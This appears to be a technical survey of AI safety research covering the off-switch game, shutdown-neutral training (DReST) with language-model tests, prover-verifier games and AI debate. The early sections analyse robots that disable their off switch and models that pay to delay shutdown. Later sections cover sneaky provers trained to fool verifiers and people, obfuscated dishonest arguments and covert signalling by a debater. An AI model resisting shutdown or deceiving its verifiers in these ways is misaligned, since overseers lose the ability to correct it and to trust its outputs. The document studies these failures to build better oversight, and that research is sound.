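The theorem assumes a rational human. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $3 - 5e$, and the robot should still wait if $e$ is below 40%. But if the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should wait only if $e$ is below about 2%. A robot that is certain the plan is good has no reason to prefer waiting even if the human is perfectly rational, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

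Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the plan. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on what the plan is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

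Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot may sometimes be right to refuse to be switched off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance this incentive against usefulness.

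The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could disable the switch and learn $U$ another way before deciding, it would also earn 3 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) presents scenarios where programming errors remove the robot's incentive to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general model behind the game, a robot learns a person's reward function while helping them. Two changes to the numbers above illustrate this loss of incentive. First, suppose the programmers leave out the possibility that the plan does harm, so the robot believes $U$ is either 4 or 2. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the human is mistaken, and it does better by disabling the switch in advance.

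Alternatively, suppose the robot considers both cases, but a bug in its reward function values the bad plan at +1 instead of −8. The robot correctly infers from the human's command that the plan is the bad one, but it still calculates that going ahead is better than stopping. In both examples, the error that makes shutdown necessary also makes the robot resist it. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

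### Making an agent neutral about when it stops

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to make shutdown acceptable even to an agent with bad goals. They want an agent that prefers more reward to less among trajectories (courses of action and their results) of the same length, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. They count an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

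Their reward scheme is called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same small game several times and can't tell the rounds apart. In round $i$, collecting coins worth $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward.

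With two rounds, two lengths and $\lambda$ = 0.9, an agent that always collects everything it can earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns $0.9^{0.5}$, or 0.949, if it repeats the first length, and $0.9^{-0.5}$, or 1.054, if it switches. Because the agent can't tell the rounds apart, it must choose the longer length with the same probability $p$ in each, so the lengths match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is smallest at $p$ = 0.5. Choosing at random with this probability earns 2.001 on average, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length. An agent that remembered the first round could earn more by alternating, so the result depends on keeping the rounds indistinguishable.

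The general result, Theorem 5.1, is that every optimal policy has the greatest possible neutrality and usefulness when there is more than one round. Thornley and colleagues define neutrality as the entropy of the choice between lengths, which is 1 bit when there are two equally likely lengths. They define usefulness as the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

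The theorem covers choices between certain outcomes, but shutdown in the real world is uncertain. Thornley and colleagues therefore need a further argument that a neutral agent would never give anything up to change the probability of an early shutdown. They compare an agent that did so to someone who chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. The argument is plausible, but the theorem about the optimum doesn't prove it. The argument also leaves open what the agent does when it can influence shutdown without giving anything up.

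In the first experiments, ordinary agents in a simple grid learned to nearly always press a button that delayed shutdown, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks and tested them on new grids. DReST agents reached a neutrality of about 0.75 bits, compared with zero for ordinary agents. The DReST agents also scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness, depending on the training algorithm, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the random choices prevented overfitting.

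Later experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two language models with 8 billion parameters. One test let them give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a model writes a speech and faces a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then drop by one point. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it. A neutral model would not, because it would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

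| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |

Training included only choices between outcomes that were certain, so the second row shows that the models generalised. Greater randomness can't explain the change, since it would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. But a fully neutral agent would never pay to influence shutdown, and these models still put a probability of 23% to 30% on paying. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when this would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it partly learned to avoid the topic. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns.

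Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent always takes the long run, while a DReST agent averages 50.5 coins and still has a perfect usefulness score. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They expect neutral agents to be useful in deployment, where such an agent would act as if it couldn't affect the length of its run, but they haven't tested this yet. Some loss is unavoidable, because the expected score that the neutral choice gives up, half a point in the speech example, is the incentive to delay shutdown.

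Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary, because an agent that cares about human preferences should take an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be disastrous, as the robot does in the off-switch game. But Carey's scenarios show how a bug can block that inference, and DReST is meant for agents whose goals have gone wrong. DReST would be a useful backup only if neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good goals. Thornley and colleagues think it may be, because neutrality is a simple property and a developer can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how well neutrality generalises compared with other properties.

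## What does equilibrium guarantee in a game between a prover and a verifier?

In a prover-verifier game, a strong but untrusted model tries to convince a weaker, trusted one that a claim is true. If the verifier commits to its strategy first and has a perfect strategy available, then at equilibrium it accepts every true claim and the prover can't convince it of a false one. Under most other orders of play, an equilibrium can be useless. If no perfect strategy is available, the verifier may accept false claims with great confidence even at equilibrium.

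### The game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the game for yes-or-no problems that are hard to solve but easier to check. The prover sees the problem $x$ and sends a message $m$. The verifier gives a probability $v(x,m)$ that the answer is yes, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The prover's loss is $-\ln v(x,m)$, which falls as the verifier's probability of yes rises, whatever the right answer is. The two players therefore have the same interest when the right answer is yes and opposite interests when it is no.

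Suppose the question is whether a number is composite. For 8,633 the prover can send the factor 89, and the verifier only has to divide. For 8,627, which is prime, no message will survive the division. A verifier that accepts exactly when the message is a proper factor has both of the properties that Anil and colleagues want:

- **Completeness:** some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim.
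- **Soundness:** no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

Completeness needs only one good prover, while soundness has to hold against all of them, including provers that never appeared in training.

### Why the order of play matters

Choosing a strategy here means fixing a network's weights. Anil and colleagues consider all eight orders in which the prover and the verifier could choose strategies and the problem could be revealed. The table groups these orders by result.

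| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover and the problem in either order | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then the problem | No | Yes | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover tells nothing |
| Problem revealed before the verifier chooses (four orders) | No | No | The verifier is trivial |

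The trivial verifier is the easiest failure to understand. Once the problem is fixed, a verifier can get zero loss without checking anything, by always saying yes if the right answer is yes and always saying no otherwise. This is like training a new verifier for each problem with the answer in the training data.

When the prover moves first, it does best by hiding what it knows. Suppose half the claims are true and the verifier can't solve any problem unaided. If the prover proves every true claim, the verifier learns that a missing proof means a false claim and gives it a probability of zero, so the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover sends the same blank message every time, the verifier can only give each claim a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Whatever the prover does, a verifier that responds optimally gives an average probability of yes equal to the share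 of true claims. With a logarithmic loss, the prover's average loss is higher when that probability varies between claims than when it is constant. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic. It depends on the shape of the loss, because a prover rewarded with the probability itself would earn the same average however much it revealed.

When both players choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends only blank messages and the verifier ignores all messages. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore informative messages and would learn nothing from reading blank ones.

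### Why the verifier has to lead

The theorem for the first row of the table assumes that the verifier's options include a perfect strategy $v^*$, one that is complete and sound. The proof also assumes that every problem has a nonzero chance of coming up, and that the prover can send any message and picks the best one for each problem.

An equilibrium verifier must be complete and sound. If the verifier committed to $v^*$, the prover would respond by proving every true claim and could not get a false one accepted, so the verifier's loss would be zero, the lowest possible. An equilibrium verifier must do at least as well, so it gives the right answer with certainty on every problem, which makes it complete. It is also sound, because if some message gave a false claim any chance of acceptance, the prover would send that message and the verifier's loss would rise above zero.

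Conversely, suppose a verifier is complete and sound, and a prover convinces it of every true claim. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't improve. The prover can't improve either, because no message would convince the verifier of a false claim. They are therefore at an equilibrium.

(The requirement that the prover chooses separately for each problem matters because of the logarithm. A sound verifier gives false claims a probability of zero, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does, and a prover that cared only about this average would have no reason to prove the true claims.)

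### What the perfect verifier contributes

The first half of the proof works only because a loss of zero is achievable, and $v^*$ makes it achievable. Suppose instead that half the claims are true, and that for one false claim in ten the prover can write a fake proof that no available verifier can tell from a real one. The verifier's best response to an apparent proof is then to output yes with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. This is an equilibrium in which the verifier assigns a probability of 91% to every false claim that comes with a fake proof. Making fakes rarer raises the probability it assigns to the false claims that still have them. If the prover could write fake proofs for only one false claim in 1,000, that probability would be 99.9%.

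The theorem shows that if the available networks include a perfect checker, equilibrium play will select one. This is useful because the developer doesn't have to know which network it is or how it works. But the theorem assumes that such a checker exists, so it doesn't show that a weak verifier can check a strong prover. A safety argument would mostly need to establish that the checker exists, and the game doesn't help establish this for a claim such as "this plan has no dangerous side effects".

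### Two small experiments

Anil and colleagues first tested the game on a single-bit task they call the binary erasure channel. The prover sees a 0 or a 1, and the verifier has to guess the bit from the prover's message alone. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, so it can't forge a proof that the bit is 1.

Suppose the prover proves half of the 1s and sends a blank for everything else. Two thirds of the blanks then come from 0s, so the verifier gives a blank a one-in-three chance of being a 1, and is nearly certain that a proof comes from a 1. If the prover treats these responses as fixed, it gains by proving more of the 1s. As it does, blanks become stronger evidence of a 0, and this continues until the prover proves every 1. Anil and colleagues show that gradient descent ends there if every permitted message has some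 probability at the start and the verifier learns faster than the prover. A prover that leads would take into account that proving more 1s makes the verifier less likely to read a blank as a 1, and they show that in this case gradient descent ends with the prover sending only blanks.

In the second task, the problem is a 10 × 10 image containing a red or blue plus sign. The prover always argues for blue, and the verifier can look at only part of the image. The verifier learned to look where the prover pointed and to accept only if it found a blue plus there. When the plus was red, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find.

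High accuracy during training would not have shown that the verifier was sound, because it might have recognised some habit of that particular prover. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim on both tasks. It rejected every false one too, except that direct optimisation on the image task lowered its score to 0.99. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer accepted every false claim under attack. (The tables label these scores as precision, but a score of zero alongside perfect recall makes sense only as the share of false claims rejected, which is what the captions call it.)

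The image results come from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint that did best under attack, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. They show that training can find a nearly sound verifier on this task, but not that it does so reliably.

### School mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. The verifier estimates whether a written solution reaches the right answer. The prover is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when helpful, or with a wrong one when sneaky.

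Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this game, again with the verifier leading. Their assumptions implicitly allow a perfect verifier, because the verifier can be any function of the problem and the solution, and some such function judges every solution correctly. Such a verifier could also solve the problem without help, so the theorem doesn't describe a weak verifier checking a strong prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models don't match the theorem's assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

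In the main experiments, both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, a new verifier learned to judge solutions written by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, and then a new prover learned to convince that verifier. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

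Verifiers also became better at resisting new provers trained only to attack them. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack within a limit of 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several rounds. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

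The reward that worked best departs from the theorem's conditions by giving a flat penalty to any solution that convinces the verifier less than average, even a correct one from the helpful prover. A reward closer to those conditions led to worse training. The helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier then learned to tell the styles apart instead of checking the mathematics. The theorem does not predict this shortcut because a perfect verifier would gain nothing from it.

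The purpose was to make solutions easier for people to check. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. A prover trained only to get the right answer eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging solutions by less heavily optimised models. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy improved only half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness, reaching about 60% compared with about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

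People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This result comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it. If it holds, the game trains a model to deceive both people and the verifier, and a developer would have to avoid using that model or prompt.

All of this relied on a known answer for every training problem. Without one, the developer couldn't label the wrong solutions for the verifier or reward the sneaky prover for writing them.

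### A translator to avoid the loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is told the right answer, writes convincing arguments for a wrong one.

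They prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly those in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here requires only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver is right, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' definition also required the prover to be right every time. The new definition suits real models better, since a model can give checkable proofs for the problems it solves and still fail on others. The theorem's proof again assumes that a perfect classifier is available.

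Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. Training raised the solver's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%. Adding the translator barely changed accuracy (56.9%), because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%.

The comparison may overstate the translator's advantage because the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also ran no tests with people. The translations became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but neither result shows that a person would find the translations easier to check. The experiment does show that the system kept the solver's accuracy, which follows almost directly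 from requiring the translator to keep the solver's answer.

When the solver is wrong, the translator in the theorem earns the most reward by arguing for the wrong answer as persuasively as it can. This is harmless against a perfect verifier, but not against a real one. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the sign of the reward when the solver was wrong, so a translation that was more convincing than average lost reward.

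### Allowing for errors

A learned verifier will make some mistakes, so a useful theorem has to allow for them. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, measure two kinds of error. The completeness error $\varepsilon_c$ is the highest probability of rejecting a true claim when the prover is trying to prove it. The soundness error $\varepsilon_s$ is the highest probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does. They call a protocol valid if

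$$\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s < 1.$$

A verifier that ignored its input and accepted with probability $q$ would have errors of $1-q$ and $q$, which sum to 1. A verifier is therefore valid if it does better than guessing on its worst problems.

Repeating a valid protocol can make it far more reliable. If the verifier accepts true claims at least 90% of the time and false ones at most 60% of the time, running the protocol 100 times and requiring more than 75 acceptances brings both errors below one in 1,000. This works only if the verifier makes fresh random choices in each run. A network that always responds the same way would make the same mistake 100 times. *Trust but Verify* (2026) raises a similar concern about using a frozen language model as the verifier. In theory, each extra round of questions reduces the chance that a false claim survives, but a model near the limit of its competence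 may fail to detect the flaw at all, or reject a valid argument.

Hammond and Adam-Day claim in Proposition 7 that the equivalence proved by Anil and colleagues fails once the best available verifier has some soundness error. A valid protocol may then not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium may not be valid. Their counterexample for the second claim doesn't work as printed, because the prover could do better with another strategy, but a working one is easy to find. Suppose one verifier accepts every proved truth and accepts any false claim half the time, so it is valid. Another is right on everything except two very rare problems, where it rejects a true claim and accepts a false one. The average loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the second verifier, even though its two errors sum to almost 2.

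They therefore replace the average loss with the worst case. The verifier minimises $\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s$, and the prover minimises $\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_s$, so the prover helps the verifier accept true claims and tries to make it accept false ones. The players can also exchange several messages. With these changes, if a valid protocol exists, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier as leader (Theorem 8).

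"Approximate" here depends on the verifier's tolerance, which Hammond and Adam-Day set to the difference between 1 and the lowest total error the verifier can guarantee. If that lowest total is 0.2, the tolerance is 0.8, and any total below 1 counts as close enough. The theorem therefore requires neither a perfect verifier nor an exact equilibrium, but it guarantees only that the verifier beats guessing, not that a small departure from equilibrium causes only a small error.

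Worst-case error is also much harder to train on than average error, since a sample of problems may not include the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day offer two partial answers. Proposition 9 gives conditions under which a low average error on enough data implies a nearly optimal worst case, though they say these conditions don't always hold. Proposition 10 adds a third player that searches for the true claim and the false claim the verifier handles worst, and shows that this game has the same equilibria. The extra player would have to be able to find any problem, including those nobody thought to collect.

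Allowing errors and several messages also widens the range of claims a verifier can check. With a single message and no soundness error, it can check only claims in the complexity class NP, which have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Many rounds of questions and a small chance of error extend the range to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

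Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the protocol from Theorem 8 and a version with two cooperating provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They also ran the models ten times on each test problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such problems than the verifier alone, which is some evidence of better worst-case performance. But training used neither the worst-case loss nor a method for finding equilibria with a leader, so the experiment does little to test the theorem.

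### A verifier proved sound in advance

In all of these games the verifier learns, so its soundness depends on how training went. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) fixes the verifier beforehand. This verifier is an ordinary algorithm with a mathematical proof of soundness, and only the prover learns.

The test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. It can prove this by also giving −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. The second check shows that any number dividing both 48 and 18 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger. The wrong answer 3 passes the first check, but no whole numbers can satisfy the second, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The wrong answer 12 fails the first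 check because it doesn't divide 18.

The general soundness condition, as stated in lecture slides from MIT, is that for every input and every wrong output, any lying prover convinces the verifier with probability at most δ. In this example δ is zero. The bound does not depend on training, so it holds even for a model that trained badly, stopped training halfway, or is trying to deceive the verifier. Soundness therefore does not require the safety argument's third premise, that training comes near the optimum.

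Training determines only how often the model succeeds. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if, with high probability over a random input, it gives the right answer and convinces the verifier of it. They propose training one either by imitating transcripts of successful proofs or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's decision as the reward, and prove that training converges under certain assumptions. Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, reports that the best version of the first method produced a model that proved its answer 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, the user gets a rejection instead of an unnoticed error.

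In this guarantee, soundness holds on every input and against every prover, while the success rate is an average over a distribution and could fall if the inputs changed. This arrangement is safer than the reverse, because unfamiliar inputs can make the system less useful but can't make an accepted answer less reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes soundness from the success rate in this way.

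However, someone has to write the verifier, which requires an exact definition of a right answer and a known way to prove that an answer is right, as there is for greatest common divisors. Hammond and Adam-Day designed their code task for cases where turning the specification into something a formal tool could check is impractical or impossible, and they suspect that learned verifiers will scale better to real systems. A developer who uses a learned verifier gives up the proof of soundness and has to rely on attacks like those of Anil and colleagues, which can find flaws but can't rule them out.

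## Is honesty the winning strategy in a debate between AI systems?

Honesty provably wins a debate between AI systems if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If their power is limited, the best proof so far covers questions whose correct answer has an argument that doesn't hinge on a few details. All the proofs assume that a human judge gives the right answer to the last, small question that a debate comes down to.

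*AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The paper hypothesizes that optimal play produces honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. This hypothesis rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper says is an empirical question in any particular setting. If the claim is true, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

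In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument. But each debater chose the statements that the other would find hardest to answer, so the result is evidence about the other lines too.

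### Why a limited judge can decide hard questions

*AI safety via debate* models the human judge as a fast algorithm $H$ that says yes or no. Alone, $H$ can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If Alice may make one statement, she can give $H$ a short proof to check, which lets it answer questions in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further turn again extends the range of questions $H$ can answer. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE (Theorem 1).

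The proof uses a standard fact about PSPACE. For every yes-or-no question $q$ in this class, the answer is yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

The correct answer is "yes" exactly when there is a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which $H$ says yes. This is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy if she argues for "yes", so with optimal play she wins exactly when "yes" is correct.

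For example, suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. The judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to split her count into primes below 500 and primes above. The true counts are 95 and 73, which don't add up to 170, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 95 and 75, Bob challenges the upper half, and she has to split that too. After about ten rounds she is making a claim about a single number, which the judge can test. An honest Alice wins whichever half Bob challenges. For the primes below $2^{100}$, the debate takes only about 100 rounds.

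Bob's task is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know which half contains the error. That could mean counting an enormous number of primes below $2^{100}$. Theorem 1 allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

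Alice and Bob are debating whether a 2,048-bit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges that together reach its square root. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten more. After five rounds of guessing, the chance that his range still contains a factor is one in 100,000.

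Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried by their physics questions, because for all the ones they were studying, they could construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To do this, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

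Refusing to trust long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest debater can then say about an honest argument what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated one, that it contains an error he can't find. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all steps of the dishonest one.

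Theorem 1 does not hold for debaters with limited power, because optimal play may require work that neither can do. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such debates can establish only claims in the class MA. Roughly, these are claims with a proof that is short enough to write out in full and that a fast checker can verify using random choices.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works within that limit and shows how little human effort a debate then needs. Everyone agrees on a set of instructions, such as a procedure for checking every clause of a contract. Alice follows the instructions and writes down every step. Bob follows them too and points to a step that Alice got wrong. The judge checks only that step.

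Obfuscation fails here because the instructions determine what each step should be, so Bob can find an error by doing the same work as Alice and comparing the results. For a computation of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs work proportional to $T \log T$, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions however large $T$ is (Theorem 5.3). The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Theorem 7.1 extends this to cases where Alice proposes her own solution and argues for it, provided a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

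People don't always agree, so a further version of the protocol lets human answers vary. For example, one step in a review of research on caffeine and learning might be to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice predicts the share of raters who would say yes, and if Bob objects, the developer polls raters. The protocol works if changing the raters' probabilities by a small amount $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$ (Theorem 6.2). The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but at $K$ = 1 the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of one disputed step. It requires so many because the protocol tests whether Alice's prediction is off by a sixth of a percentage point.

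Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that even a small tolerance lets Alice shift each prediction slightly without losing the debate, and so signal something unrelated to the question. The total information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, a debater who wins with true statements can still choose which ones the judge hears, and a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the choice was harmless.

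The larger drawback of the 2023 protocol is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. The original game was attractive because the debaters explored a single path through an argument too long for anyone to write down.

### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that explore only part of an argument. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The protocol dates from 2025, and the version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The rules are:

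1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward that depends on how far Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which implies a new probability for the question. Alice gains if it has moved in the direction she predicted and loses if it has moved the other way, in proportion to the size of the move.
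4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and this answer takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise by a constant factor from one round to the next.

In the factoring example, Bob assigns zero probability to the number being prime. He also says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. The two statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a range and splits it, Bob gives each of the ten new ranges a 1% chance. He never locates the factor, but Alice can't either. She therefore can't predict which way his probabilities are wrong, and on average she gains nothing.

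Bob can misuse this freedom against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion requires 100 subclaims, all true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 1% chance of being false. Her conclusion is then certainly false under his joint distribution, although his probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims has ρ = 100. If the conclusion is a majority vote and two thirds of the subclaims support it, ρ is only 4. (The error in the earlier preprint came from defining stability with conditional probabilities.)

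Theorem 6.1 shows that if Alice has a stable decomposition with $d$ levels and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, honesty earns her at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob. The theorem also shows that for every strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 90% of the time, that Bob limits her to about 90% of what honesty would earn. So in every Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that she has such decompositions for nearly all of them (Theorem 6.2, which also covers approximate equilibria).

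Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. The construction adjusts his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, until she no longer can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to adapt. The proof's bound on the compute Bob needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten.

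The protocol can reject false claims without stability. But if Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, and the developer can see this from her low average reward. The need for stable arguments is a serious restriction in mathematics, where one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

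### Checking one claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Bob says so and Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the process repeats for that subclaim. After $d$ rounds, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

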